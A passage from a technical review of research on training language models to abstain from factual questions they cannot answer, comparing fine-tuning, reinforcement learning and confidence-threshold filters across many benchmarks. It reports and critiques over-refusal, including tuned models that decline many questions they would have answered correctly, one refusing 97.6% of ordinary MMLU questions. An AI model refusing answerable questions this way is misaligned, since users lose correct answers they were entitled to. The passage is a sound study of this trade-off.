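In the last category, the right answer is a rejected reply. Sun and colleagues argue that rewarding right answers without evidence may encourage speculation. But their threshold is 1.0, so when the passages are unhelpful, this category includes even questions that the model gets right nine times in ten. Training then makes the model less likely to give those right answers. The pairs in the Idk experiments never did this.

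They started from Llama models that other researchers had trained to cope with irrelevant passages. They combined the DPO loss with the supervised loss on the chosen replies and a smaller loss for predicting the question's category. The test set had 3,000 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, another set of short factual questions. The table converts their scores into replies per 100 questions, rounded to whole numbers. "Right" includes only right answers to questions inside at least one boundary, so "other" includes any right answers to questions outside both.

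| Model | Before: right / other / declined | After: right / other / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46 / 54 / 0 | 42 / 22 / 36 |
| Llama 2 13B | 52 / 48 / 0 | 49 / 26 / 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43 / 53 / 4 | 46 / 22 / 32 |

Errors fell sharply with only a small loss of right answers, and Llama 3 lost none overall. Still, about 14 of the 36 questions that Llama 2 7B declined were inside a boundary. When only the passages contained the answer, Llama 2 7B's share of right answers fell from 61.7% to 52.8%.

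The results also depend on the training mixture. In the main experiment, 70% of the training examples favoured a refusal. With 50%, Llama 2 7B gave about 47 right answers and 34 other answers per 100 questions, and declined to answer 19. The paper's introduction describes 10,000 preference examples, but the headline score, 64.1% overall accuracy, matches the run with 5,000. Doubling the data lowered accuracy to 56.2%. The headline score also appears in the comparisons of settings, so the researchers seem to have used the test questions to choose the settings.

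To test whether both boundaries matter, Sun and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B with each one alone. Using only the model's own knowledge gave about 21 right answers and 29 other answers per 100. Using only the passages gave 32 and 19. Sun and colleagues score accuracy against the combined boundary, which favours the full method, just as moving the test labels would favour a high threshold in the Idk experiment. But the full method also gave clearly more right answers, and labels based only on the model's own knowledge led to fewer right answers and more others than labels based only on the passages. A developer who adds search to a model therefore can't rely on abstention labels made without search.

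Checking whether a passage contains the answer is easier than checking whether a model knows it, but it still takes judgment. In 100 cases labelled by three people, GPT-4o agreed with the majority 93% of the time and string matching only 76%. In one case, the question was what money to take to the Bahamas, and the passage mentioned that the government had introduced Bahamian dollar notes in 1966. GPT-4o judged that this implied the answer, but the human judgment was that it wasn't explicit enough. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their test of the model's own knowledge is also imperfect, because the result can change with the prompt.

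In *Know the Unknown*, published in the Findings of the same conference, Li, Tang and Yang (2025) of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology also study questions that come with a context. They blame instruction datasets that emphasise producing answers for models' difficulty in admitting what they don't know. Their method, uncertainty-and-sensitivity-aware tuning (US-Tuning), has two stages. The first trains the model to recognise when a question is beyond its knowledge, and the second uses what they call causal prompts to make it better at following instructions. Separating the stages makes sense because a model that has just learned to abstain still has to follow the rest of a user's request.

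Li and colleagues report that, after tuning, Llama 2 7B improved by up to 34.7% on questions beyond its knowledge and beat GPT-4 by 4.2% in overall performance. They also report that it gave fewer incorrect answers when it had a context and hallucinated less on general questions without one. The gain on questions beyond its knowledge doesn't by itself rule out excessive abstention, since a model that declined every question would score perfectly on them. The overall comparison with GPT-4 is better evidence that the tuned model kept answering questions it could answer.

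## Whether to train abstention or measure uncertainty at answer time

The methods described so far train the model to decide when to abstain. A developer can instead leave the model unchanged, estimate how likely each answer is to be right, and have a program withhold any answer whose estimate falls below a cut-off. Researchers call this selective answering.

The main attraction of selective answering is that it can apply the break-even rule directly. If the program has a fair estimate of p, it can set the cut-off at L/(1 + L), which is 0.5 for a user with L = 1 and 0.9 for a user with L = 9. One model then serves both users, and an answer withheld from the second can still be shown to the first. C. K. Chow set out the optimal rule of this kind in 1970. Selective answering also leaves the model's answers unchanged, so it can't teach the model to decline questions it knows. If a better way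 to estimate p appears, the developer can use it without retraining the model.

### Estimating the chance that an answer is right

There are four common measures of confidence.

- **Agreement among samples.** The model answers the question several times, and the confidence is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping answers with the same meaning before computing the entropy.
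- **Token probability.** The program averages the log-probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. This costs almost nothing, but the result depends on wording as well as on the fact.
- **P(True).** The program shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token.
- **Stated confidence.** The model writes down how likely it is to be right. These figures are often too high, and they can change a lot with the prompt.

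The probes described earlier do the same job from the model's activations, but they need marked answers to learn from.

None of these scores is automatically a probability. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, show how much this matters. They applied P(True) to answers from Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, with cut-offs of 0.65 and 0.85. With the raw score, the program released 71.0% of answers and 35.7% of those were wrong. They then used 500 marked answers to fit a curve that converts the score into a probability:

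$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha z+\beta)}},$$

where z is the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False", and α and β are the fitted constants. With this correction, the program released 20.2% of answers and 23.0% were wrong. Selective answering therefore avoids retraining the model, but it still needs some questions with known answers.

### Two early results that seem to disagree

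Zhang and colleagues compared R-Tuning-U, which learns from the entropy of sampled answers to the training questions, with measuring agreement among sampled answers at test time. For the second method, they fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way, sampled ten answers to each test question and took the most common one. R-Tuning-U had the higher average precision in all 12 comparisons. The table shows the results for the two larger models, along with results for the ordinarily tuned model when its answers are ranked by the probability it gave them.

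| Test set and model | R-Tuning-U | Agreement among 10 | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, LLaMA-7B | 94.39 | 87.92 | 93.32 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-13B | 95.39 | 89.40 | 94.00 |
| ParaRel, new domains, LLaMA-7B | 76.44 | 72.13 | 78.08 |
| ParaRel, new domains, LLaMA-13B | 80.87 | 69.12 | 64.12 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-7B | 64.69 | 48.34 | 58.16 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-13B | 66.00 | 58.69 | 51.93 |

R-Tuning-U's 6-point lead in average precision for LLaMA-13B on ParaRel shrinks to 1.4 points if the ordinary model's answers are ranked by their probability, which takes one pass, instead of by agreement among ten samples, which takes ten. Agreement among ten samples can take only ten values, so many answers tie, and average precision falls when right and wrong answers share the top rank. R-Tuning-U also answered more of these questions correctly (70.5% against 65.8%), which raises average precision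 even if its ranking is no better.

The researchers also ranked the ordinary model's answers using only R-Tuning-U's probability of being "sure". For LLaMA-13B on ParaRel, this scored 79.68, well below the score for agreement. A model may find it harder to judge another model's answers than its own, but the result casts doubt on whether the learned statement of certainty produced most of the lead.

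Xu and colleagues reached the opposite result with Llama-2-Chat 7B. They compared their trained model, RLKF, with all four measures applied to the untrained model, choosing cut-offs on 100 validation questions from each dataset. The table gives right, wrong and declined answers per 100 questions, calculated from their accuracy and truthfulness figures, followed by the reliability score.

| Method | Arithmetic: right / wrong / declined | Reliability | GSM8K: right / wrong / declined | Reliability |
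|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 37.7 / 44.6 / 17.7 | 52.3 | 13.9 / 27.8 / 58.3 | 38.2 |
| P(True) | 17.6 / 28.7 / 53.7 | 42.5 | 19.5 / 60.7 / 19.8 | 35.4 |
| Stated confidence | 16.7 / 49.8 / 33.5 | 39.0 | 4.8 / 88.4 / 6.8 | 11.1 |
| Agreement | 37.9 / 20.1 / 42.0 | 62.3 | 20.1 / 22.9 / 57.0 | 44.6 |
| RLKF | 31.9 / 11.9 / 56.2 | 56.5 | 17.0 / 40.4 / 42.6 | 41.5 |

Agreement had the highest reliability on both tests, but Xu and colleagues estimate that it takes ten times as much inference. They count five samples, plus a ChatGPT call to extract the answer from each. With a simple program to extract the answers, it would take about five times as much.

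On arithmetic, agreement gave 6 more right answers per 100 than RLKF but also 8 more wrong ones, so it is better only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.73 times as much harm as a right answer does good. On GSM8K, agreement gave more right answers and far fewer wrong ones, so it is better for any user. RLKF had learned about these problems from the same measure, agreement among samples.

Small differences in this table mean little. The token-probability method got 37.7% of the arithmetic problems right while declining some of them, yet in the main experiments the untrained model got only 36.1% right while answering nearly all of them. Declining problems can't increase the number of correct answers, so the prompts or the marking probably differed between the two experiments.

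The two papers' results are compatible because their experiments differed. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned both of their models on reference answers, tested short facts and multiple-choice questions, and compared the methods mainly by average precision, which needs no fixed cut-off. Xu and colleagues left one model untrained, tested calculation, and scored each method at a single cut-off. Their methods also declined very different shares of the questions, so the scores reflect both how well each method chose which questions to decline and how often it declined.

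### A comparison at equal answer rates

Zhang, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences removed that last problem in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to abstain, then set the cut-off for selective answering so that it answered the same share of questions as each trained model. They tested on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers both well-known and obscure subjects. The table gives the percentage of answers that were wrong, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. UCPO is a 2026 reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the advantage of abstaining during training.

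| Trained method | Its own error rate | Untrained model, semantic entropy | Untrained model, probe | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98 | 23.61 | 24.77 | 20.86 |
| TruthRL | 26.93 | 31.29 | 31.46 | 26.04 |
| UCPO | 31.96 | 24.63 | 26.14 | 22.55 |

Selective answering with the untrained model beat R-Tuning and UCPO but lost to TruthRL, the method with the three-valued reward. The study doesn't equalise inference compute. Semantic entropy required ten extra samples per question, but the probe added only a small classifier to a single answer, so the probe results come close to an equal-compute comparison. With the probe, selective answering beat R-Tuning by 4.2 points and lost to TruthRL by 4.5.

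The result may understate how well R-Tuning works. The researchers trained for four passes through the data instead of one, which raises the risk that the model memorises answers it didn't know. They included no reasoning in the training targets, but prompted the untrained models to reason before answering. They also excluded every question on which any method produced an invalid reply. Most of the invalid replies came from the untrained models, so the exclusion favoured selective answering.

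Zhang, Wang and colleagues then asked why TruthRL did better. At a fixed answer rate, a method can reduce errors by correcting answers or by choosing better which ones to withhold. If c is the answer rate and r₀ the model's original error rate, the new error rate is

$$r=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong. G_ans is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of correct answers it made wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered.

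Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and a filter withholds 30 of the answers, 24 of which were wrong. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, or 22.9%. If training also corrects four more answers than it makes wrong, 12 errors remain, or 17.1%.

On average, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the original model had got wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a filter based on semantic entropy and 59.5% for one based on token probability. TruthRL was therefore no better than the semantic entropy filter at choosing when to abstain, and its advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

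This suggests training a model only to answer correctly and then adding a filter, as in the last column of the table. With a probe as the filter, this approach had an average error rate 1.5 points lower than three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, and it won 17 of 27 comparisons. The whole lead came from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model. On the other two models, TruthRL had the lower error rate, by 0.3 points on average. The result strongly supports keeping the decision to abstain outside the model, but gives weaker support for leaving the model untrained.

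Terven and colleagues tested a similar alternative, in which a separately trained copy of Qwen3-14B checked the original model's answers. At a cut-off of τ, a right answer earned 1 − τ, a wrong answer lost τ and an abstention earned 0. Averaged over cut-offs of 0.65 and 0.85 on TriviaQA, four versions of reinforcement learning scored between −0.027 and +0.009, calibrated P(True) scored +0.024 and the trained checker scored +0.042. The checker released more answers than calibrated P(True) (30.9% against 20.2%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% against 23.0%).

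The reinforcement learning used only 504 questions and the checker used 2,000, so the comparison is weak evidence against training the answering model. But the checker also took less time to train, about 0.6 hours per run compared with 2 hours for the reinforcement learning.

### What training buys, and what it gives up

A model trained to abstain needs only one pass to answer or refuse, and it explains its refusals in words. Xu and colleagues stress both advantages, since a filter needs a cut-off and a refusal written in advance. A filter can easily supply an explanation too, as the system in *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) does with a template that gives a reason for the refusal and offers to look for sources. Needing only one pass matters less now that probes work from a single answer, although a filter still has to let the model finish an answer before discarding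 it.

A stronger argument for training is that a cut-off chosen on one kind of question may fail on another. When Xu and colleagues applied the token-probability cut-off from arithmetic to GSM8K, the system declined only 1.2% of the problems, and its reliability fell from 38.2 to 24.9. Terven and colleagues calibrated their filters on TriviaQA, and all the filters scored below a system that never answers when tested on Natural Questions. However, their reinforcement-learning models also scored below that system, so training did not solve the problem there.

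*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found the same weakness in a filter based on P(True). When calibrated on TriviaQA and given a cut-off of 0.75, the filter did worse on PopQA than a prompt telling the model to reply with an answer or "I abstain". Raising the cut-off could never make the filter answer more questions, but this does not show that the estimated probabilities are right.

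A trained model needs only one pass, but it usually has no adjustable cut-off. The original R-Tuning is an exception, because a program can set a cut-off on its confidence. A developer can make other trained models more cautious by adding a filter, but the filter can't recover answers the models no longer give. Retraining with a different reward may not help much either. In the experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, TruthRL's answer rate varied by less than 5 points across three abstention rewards in eight of nine settings, although Wei and colleagues had found a wider range on their own data.

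Instruction relabelling, in which Cheng and colleagues put a confidence level in the prompt, restores a setting that users can change, but the model has to learn what each level means. When Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on examples with stated cut-offs, the model didn't consistently follow cut-offs absent from training. A version trained on four cut-offs answered less often as the cut-off rose, but its choices to answer or abstain often didn't match the rule it had been trained on.

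Terven and colleagues also put the cut-off in the prompt. When they raised it from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of TriviaQA questions the model answered fell by only 2.0 percentage points. It fell by 2.2 points in a control model whose training reward ignored the stated cut-off, so there is no sign that tying the reward to the cut-off gave users more control.

A developer who knows in advance how heavily to penalize errors can train a model for that penalty alone. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained a separate model for each penalty. As the penalty increased, precision on logic puzzles rose from 84% to more than 99%, but the models gave fewer right answers. Moon reports that models trained this way beat a cut-off applied outside the model when the penalty was high, and that a single model told the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly.

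## Whether trained abstention follows the model's own knowledge

Even when a trained model correctly declines a question, its lack of knowledge may not be the reason. It may have learned to decline every question of that type, as in Goldberg's example, or it may be reacting to unusual wording.

A test on questions like those used in training can't distinguish a model that abstains based on its own knowledge from one that abstains based on the kind of question, because both approaches can work when the kinds of question stay the same. Researchers therefore also test on questions from other sources and on questions that no model could answer.

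### Questions that nobody can answer

Zhang and colleagues tested models on three sets of unanswerable questions. FalseQA contains questions that contradict common sense, such as why mice can catch cats. NEC contains questions about invented things, such as the lifespan of a creature called the Leogoteo. The third set is the unanswerable part of the SelfAware dataset. Models trained with R-Tuning refused 87% to 99% of these questions. Models with ordinary tuning refused 1% to 35%, and models without tuning refused 2% to 28%, although their prompts included the option to refuse.

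The researchers conclude that R-Tuning lets a model refuse questions that contradict common sense or lie outside its knowledge. The test supports only the claim about common sense. A model can reject the question about mice because it knows that cats catch mice. But when a model lacks a fact about a real person, nothing in the question indicates that the fact is missing.

The test also contains no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. SelfAware has 2,337 answerable questions that could have served as a check, but Zhang and colleagues used only the 1,032 unanswerable ones. Such a check matters because their OpenLLaMA-3B model trained with R-Tuning-R, the variant that replaces answers with refusals, refused 98.3% of FalseQA questions but also 97.6% of ordinary MMLU questions in subjects outside its training data.

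Odd wording may also have been a cue in the training data. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and on MMLU, LLaMA-7B's average perplexity was 116 for questions labelled uncertain and 22 for those labelled certain. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is more familiar with the questions it gets right. But a model could also learn from such data to say "unsure" whenever a question is oddly worded. The cue was weaker on ParaRel, where LLaMA-7B's averages were 52 and 46.

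Cheng and colleagues tested their models on 8,857 questions from ALCUNA, a dataset about invented entities, which were made by altering the attributes of real ones. The untrained Llama-2-Chat 7B, told to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know, declined 91.7% of them. Training raised this to 92.7–99.0%, depending on the method. With the same prompt, the untrained model declined only 55% of the questions in Natural Questions that it couldn't reliably answer. Even before training, then, the model was much better at recognizing invented entities than gaps in its knowledge of real ones.

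### Papers the model could not have read

Yang and colleagues tested missing knowledge more directly by writing 1,000 questions about scientific literature published in 2023, whose answers Llama-2-Chat 13B could not have learned. They also used the 1,000 questions that the model surely knew, on which ordinary tuning had cut accuracy to 87.7%. A third test, Non-AmbigQA, is the unambiguous subset of Natural Questions. The table gives prudence and over-conservativeness in percent.

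| Method | 2023 papers: prudence | Surely known: over-conservativeness | Non-AmbigQA: prudence | Non-AmbigQA: over-conservativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 28.90 | 1.50 | 19.81 | 5.03 |
| Absolute | 34.20 | 8.00 | 30.98 | 9.80 |
| Confidence, numerical | 87.30 | 5.10 | 47.30 | 12.22 |
| Confidence, verbal | 79.90 | 3.60 | 51.11 | 13.62 |
| Multisample | 86.20 | 9.40 | 64.73 | 24.37 |

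The numerical Confidence model declined most of the unknowable questions and few of the known ones. However, the two sets also differ in subject and style, since the unknowable questions are about recent papers and the model itself generated the known ones. A model that declined every question about a scientific paper would do just as well. The models had little reason to learn that rule, because their training questions were trivia. Some more general signal must have carried over from training, but it could have been unfamiliar wording rather than a lack of knowledge.

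The results on known questions also suggest that a refusal doesn't always mean the model lacks the answer. Multisample declined 9.4% of these questions, yet its accuracy was 96.2%. These add up to 105.6%, so at least 5.6% of its replies contained both a refusal and the right answer. Yang and colleagues describe such replies as unlikely, but here they made up more than half of Multisample's refusals.

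### Ordinary questions from a new source

Non-AmbigQA is the better test because the questions the model can and cannot answer come from the same source. If the model refused at random, prudence and over-conservativeness would be equal. Multisample declined 65% of the questions that the original model got wrong and 24% of those it got right, a gap of about 40 points, compared with 52 on TriviaQA. The gap also shrank from 48 points to 37 for verbal Confidence and from 38 to 21 for Absolute. All three methods were therefore still selective about which questions to decline, but less so than on TriviaQA.

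Yang and colleagues conclude that their models react to whether a question is known and don't rely on a shortcut based on TriviaQA. Their results rule out a shortcut that works only on TriviaQA, but the models could still be reacting to how hard a question is for models in general, since a question about an obscure person is hard for most of them. The same models hardly ever abstained on MMLU, so whatever they learned did not carry over to multiple-choice questions.

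Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct check on R-Tuning-R. They gave the untrained model the questions that each tuned model chose to answer. If abstention follows what the untrained model knew, that model should do well on these questions and badly on the rest. The table shows the ParaRel results in percent, with the last two columns calculated from the published figures. The "new" rows cover 16 kinds of fact absent from training.

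| Model and kinds of fact | Answered after tuning | Untrained model right on those | Untrained model right on the declined ones | Untrained model's right answers lost to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B, same | 45 | 71 | 8 | 12 |
| LLaMA-7B, same | 44 | 72 | 11 | 16 |
| LLaMA-13B, same | 44 | 79 | 12 | 17 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, new | 41 | 47 | 19 | 37 |
| LLaMA-7B, new | 28 | 63 | 23 | 49 |
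| LLaMA-13B, new | 30 | 69 | 20 | 40 |

Even on new kinds of fact, the untrained models were right about two and a half to three and a half times as often on the questions that the tuned models answered as on those they declined. This is good evidence that trained abstention depends at least partly on what the model knows. But the tuned models also declined 37% to 49% of the questions that the untrained models had answered correctly, about three times the 12% to 17% they declined on familiar kinds of fact.

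A model could do fairly well on this check by answering questions about easy kinds of fact and declining those about hard kinds. Comparing answered and declined questions within a single kind of fact would show whether the model can do more than that, but the paper reports only totals.

On new domains, the main version of R-Tuning had higher average precision than ordinary tuning in four of six comparisons, down from all six on familiar domains. On new domains in ParaRel, its average precision was 3.5 points lower with LLaMA-7B but 13 points higher with LLaMA-13B. Zhang and colleagues also trained on five datasets together and tested on HaluEval, which was not among them. R-Tuning again had higher average precision, and they call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. But HaluEval supplies a passage with each question, so that test has more to do with the model's confidence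 in its reading than with missing facts.

Zhu and colleagues trained CRaFT on TriviaQA and tested it on Natural Questions, with very different results for their two models:

| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Declined or invalid | Precision | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, untrained | 29.3 | 70.7 | 0.0 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2, permission to decline | 20.8 | 38.6 | 40.6 | 35.0 | 4.8 |
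| Llama 2, CRaFT | 15.8 | 22.4 | 61.8 | 41.4 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3, untrained | 40.3 | 59.7 | 0.0 | 40.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3, permission to decline | 31.1 | 38.6 | 30.3 | 44.6 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3, ordinary tuning | 21.0 | 48.5 | 30.5 | 30.2 | −11.7 |
| Llama 3, CRaFT | 19.0 | 27.5 | 53.5 | 40.9 | 0.4 |

After training with CRaFT, Llama 3 declined to answer more than half of the questions, but its precision rose by only 0.6 points. Declining at random would have done almost as well. Prompting the model without CRaFT training that it could decline worked better.

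Llama 3 may not have chosen at random which questions to answer. Ordinary tuning on TriviaQA lowered its precision on Natural Questions to 30.2%, so training probably damaged its answers, and sensible abstention may have made up for that damage. Testing the untrained model on the questions the trained one answered, as Zhang and colleagues did, would show how much each effect contributed. Either way, users lost about half of the right answers, and the remaining answers were no more reliable.

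### An apparent clash over supervised tuning

Xu and colleagues argue that supervised tuning generalises badly, because their arithmetic model declined to answer most GSM8K questions. Cheng and colleagues trained models on TriviaQA and tested them on Natural Questions, where supervised tuning reached a truthful rate of 69.92%, compared with 66.51% for direct preference optimisation (DPO).

The table shows results on Natural Questions for Llama-2-Chat 7B, all in percentages. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, give the share of unknown questions each model declined.

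| Method | Right answers | Truthful rate | Unknown declined, TriviaQA | Unknown declined, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 19.75 | 61.47 | 54 | 55 |
| Supervised tuning | 15.93 | 69.92 | 84 | 72 |
| DPO | 20.91 | 66.51 | 70 | 61 |
| Best-of-10 | 20.55 | 67.95 | 74 | 63 |
| PPO | 23.13 | 65.21 | 74 | 56 |
| Instruction relabelling | 15.40 | 72.30 | 88 | 76 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 75.35 | 100 | 100 |

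A model that declined every question would outscore all six methods, because 75.35% of Natural Questions counted as unknown. The two most cautious methods therefore scored highest. Cheng and colleagues say the preference methods scored lower because they encourage the model to answer more questions.

Xu's reliability score has the opposite bias when a model declines more than half of the questions. On GSM8K, the supervised model scored 20.8 and RLKF scored 41.5, even though the supervised model had a higher share of replies that were either right or refusals (84.5% against 59.6%). On new questions, both studies found that supervised tuning gave fewer right answers and more refusals than the preference-based methods, but their scores rank this behaviour differently.

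The last two columns of the table help show whether the models declined the right questions, which neither score does. Every trained model declined a smaller share of unknown questions on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA, by 10 to 18 points, while the share with prompting stayed level. PPO's 20-point advantage over prompting on TriviaQA almost disappeared on Natural Questions, although PPO still gave more right answers. Much of the improvement that training produced on TriviaQA was therefore specific to that dataset.

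On GSM8K with the cautious system prompt, the untrained model declined 53.9% of the problems and got 22.6% of its attempts right. After supervised tuning, the model declined 79.8% and got 23.2% right, so the additional refusals were hardly better than random. Training on arithmetic had taught the model to decline more often, but not to pick out the problems it would fail. Word problems have no cue to their difficulty as simple as the number of digits in an arithmetic problem.

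RLKF reached a precision of 29.6%, but the comparison was uneven. Xu and colleagues had used 2,000 GSM8K questions to train its reward model and 1,000 more in PPO, all without reference answers, while the supervised model saw none. Two of their other results suggest that this exposure mattered more than reinforcement learning did:

- Rule-based PPO, trained only on arithmetic, had a precision of 17.6% on GSM8K, lower than the untrained model's.
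- A reward model trained on arithmetic pairs alone preferred the refusal in only 41.6% of the GSM8K cases where every sampled answer was wrong. Adding GSM8K pairs raised this to 64.9%.

### Training on another model's labels

A stricter test trains a model on labels that describe a different model's knowledge. If the tuned model mainly learns which questions are hard in general, the other model's labels should work about as well as its own. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-Chat 7B on labels made from the answers of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-Chat, and scored every version against Llama's own labels. All figures in the table except precision are percentages of all test questions.

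| Source of labels | Right | Declined, unknown | Declined, known | Wrong | Truthful rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama itself | 28.57 | 46.19 | 19.24 | 6.00 | 74.75 | 82.6 |
| Mistral | 18.35 | 50.65 | 27.68 | 3.31 | 69.0 | 84.7 |
| Baichuan | 8.85 | 53.07 | 36.37 | 1.71 | 61.9 | 83.8 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model needs labels based on its own knowledge. But they also note that the Mistral and Baichuan sets contained many more "I don't know" labels, which made Llama more inclined to refuse. Llama declined 65% of the questions after training on its own labels, 78% with Mistral's and 89% with Baichuan's. The extra refusals could entirely explain the lower truthful rates with the other models' labels.

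Baichuan's labels may also have been worse at identifying which questions Llama could answer. If a model answers fewer questions because it has become stricter about its own uncertainty, it should keep its surest answers, and its precision should rise. With Baichuan's labels, Llama answered less than a third as many questions as with its own, but its precision rose by only about one point. Randomly withholding answers from the model trained on its own labels, until it answered equally few questions, would have left 8.7 right answers per 100 questions, close to the 8.85 that Llama achieved with Baichuan's labels. This evidence is weak, because marking errors may have kept precision from rising much further.

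To separate the two explanations, researchers would need training sets of equal size with equal shares of refusals. They could get these by lowering the known threshold for Mistral or by dropping some of its unknown questions. They could then test the tuned Llama on the questions where the two original models differ, and compute

$$S=P(\text{decline}\mid\text{only Mistral knows})-P(\text{decline}\mid\text{only Llama knows}).$$

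If the tuned model had learned only which questions are generally hard, S would be close to 0, provided that the two groups of questions were equally hard for other models. If it had learned to use its own knowledge, S would be clearly positive, and larger after training on Llama's labels than on Mistral's. The test questions should also cover topics absent from training. Otherwise Llama could score well just by learning from its labels that it is weak in a topic such as geography.

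### What training for reasoning does to abstention

Developers now train many models to write out their reasoning before they answer, often by rewarding correct final answers. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, rewarding only correct answers nearly eliminated abstention on factual questions. Two studies from 2025 found a similar effect on questions with no definite answer.

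*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which include questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details and outdated information. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training emphasises. A carefully written system prompt increased abstention, but the researchers don't think it resolves the models' difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty.

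In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) built a set of mathematics problems that lack the information needed to solve them. Standard reinforcement learning cut some models' refusal rates by more than 80%. Making such problems 10% of the training data restored much of the models' ability to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

A model can detect a missing quantity by reading the problem closely, so these refusals are more like rejecting the question about mice than noticing a forgotten birthplace. Song, Shi and Zhao report that the benefit extended to factual questions, where the wording helps less. This finding is more relevant here, but a higher refusal rate on factual questions would count as self-knowledge only if the questions the model declined were mostly ones it would have got wrong.

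## How many right answers are lost for each wrong answer avoided

Training a model to abstain usually costs some right answers as well as removing wrong ones. Each team reports this exchange in its own score, which makes the methods hard to compare. Dividing the right answers lost by the wrong answers avoided puts them on one scale. If the untrained model gets a share c₀ of the questions right and w₀ wrong, and the trained model gets c right and w wrong, the loss ratio is

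$$\rho=\frac{c_0-c}{w_0-w}.$$

If a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right answer does good, training changes a user's score by L(w₀ − w) − (c₀ − c). This change is positive, and the user should prefer the trained model to the untrained one, only when L is greater than the loss ratio ρ.

### The ratio on TriviaQA

In the TriviaQA experiment by Xu and colleagues, RLKF took Llama-2-Chat 7B from 58.9 right and 38.8 wrong answers per 100 questions to 50.1 and 18.1. Its loss ratio is

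$$\frac{58.9-50.1}{38.8-18.1}=\frac{8.8}{20.7}\approx 0.43.$$

A model that declined questions at random would lose c₀/w₀ right answers for each wrong answer avoided. For RLKF that is 58.9/38.8, or 1.52. A lower ratio means that the model was better than chance at declining questions it would have answered wrongly, and gives a positive Truthful Helpfulness Score.

The table also includes Zhu and colleagues' results for CRaFT, for plain correctness labels, and for the untrained model when it was allowed to decline. All answer counts are per 100 TriviaQA questions.

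| Model and method | Before: right / wrong | After: right / wrong | Right lost / wrong avoided | Loss ratio | Random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, RLKF | 58.9 / 38.8 | 50.1 / 18.1 | 8.8 / 20.7 | 0.43 | 1.52 |
| Llama 2 7B, plain labels | 54.0 / 46.0 | 41.3 / 18.3 | 12.7 / 27.7 | 0.46 | 1.17 |
| Llama 2 7B, CRaFT | 54.0 / 46.0 | 38.5 / 12.9 | 15.5 / 33.1 | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Llama 2 7B, permission only | 54.0 / 46.0 | 37.0 / 21.7 | 17.0 / 24.3 | 0.70 | 1.17 |
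| Llama 3 8B, plain labels | 66.8 / 33.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 21.4 / 20.0 | 1.07 | 2.01 |
| Llama 3 8B, CRaFT | 66.8 / 33.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 | 23.3 / 22.3 | 1.04 | 2.01 |
| Llama 3 8B, permission only | 66.8 / 33.2 | 53.9 / 20.8 | 12.9 / 12.4 | 1.04 | 2.01 |

Every method beat random abstention. The small gap between RLKF and plain labels on Llama 2 means little, because the two teams measured different accuracies for the same untrained model. The gap between Llama 2 and Llama 3 is much larger. With plain labels, Llama 3 lost slightly more right answers than it avoided wrong ones, so the untrained model is better for a user who minds a wrong answer exactly as much as they value a right one. Training Llama 3 also avoided no more wrong answers per right answer lost than adding a sentence to the prompt did.

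### What the rest of the training does to the ratio

Part of Llama 3's loss of right answers comes from fine-tuning itself rather than from learning to abstain. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned it on ordinary question-and-answer pairs, its right answers fell from 66.8 to 55.0 per 100 and its wrong answers rose from 33.2 to 38.1. Compared with that model, the one trained with plain labels gave 9.6 fewer right answers and 24.9 fewer wrong ones, or 0.39 right answers lost for each wrong answer avoided. The same calculation for Llama 2 gives 0.28.

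Llama 3 probably loses between 0.39 and 1.07 right answers to abstention itself for each wrong answer it avoids. Ordinary tuning used randomly chosen questions, including many that the model could not answer, while the plain labels kept the reference answers only for questions it could answer. Abstention training therefore probably did less damage to the model's answers than ordinary tuning. For a user choosing between the tuned model and the original, the relevant figure is 1.07, because it includes the whole loss, whatever the cause.

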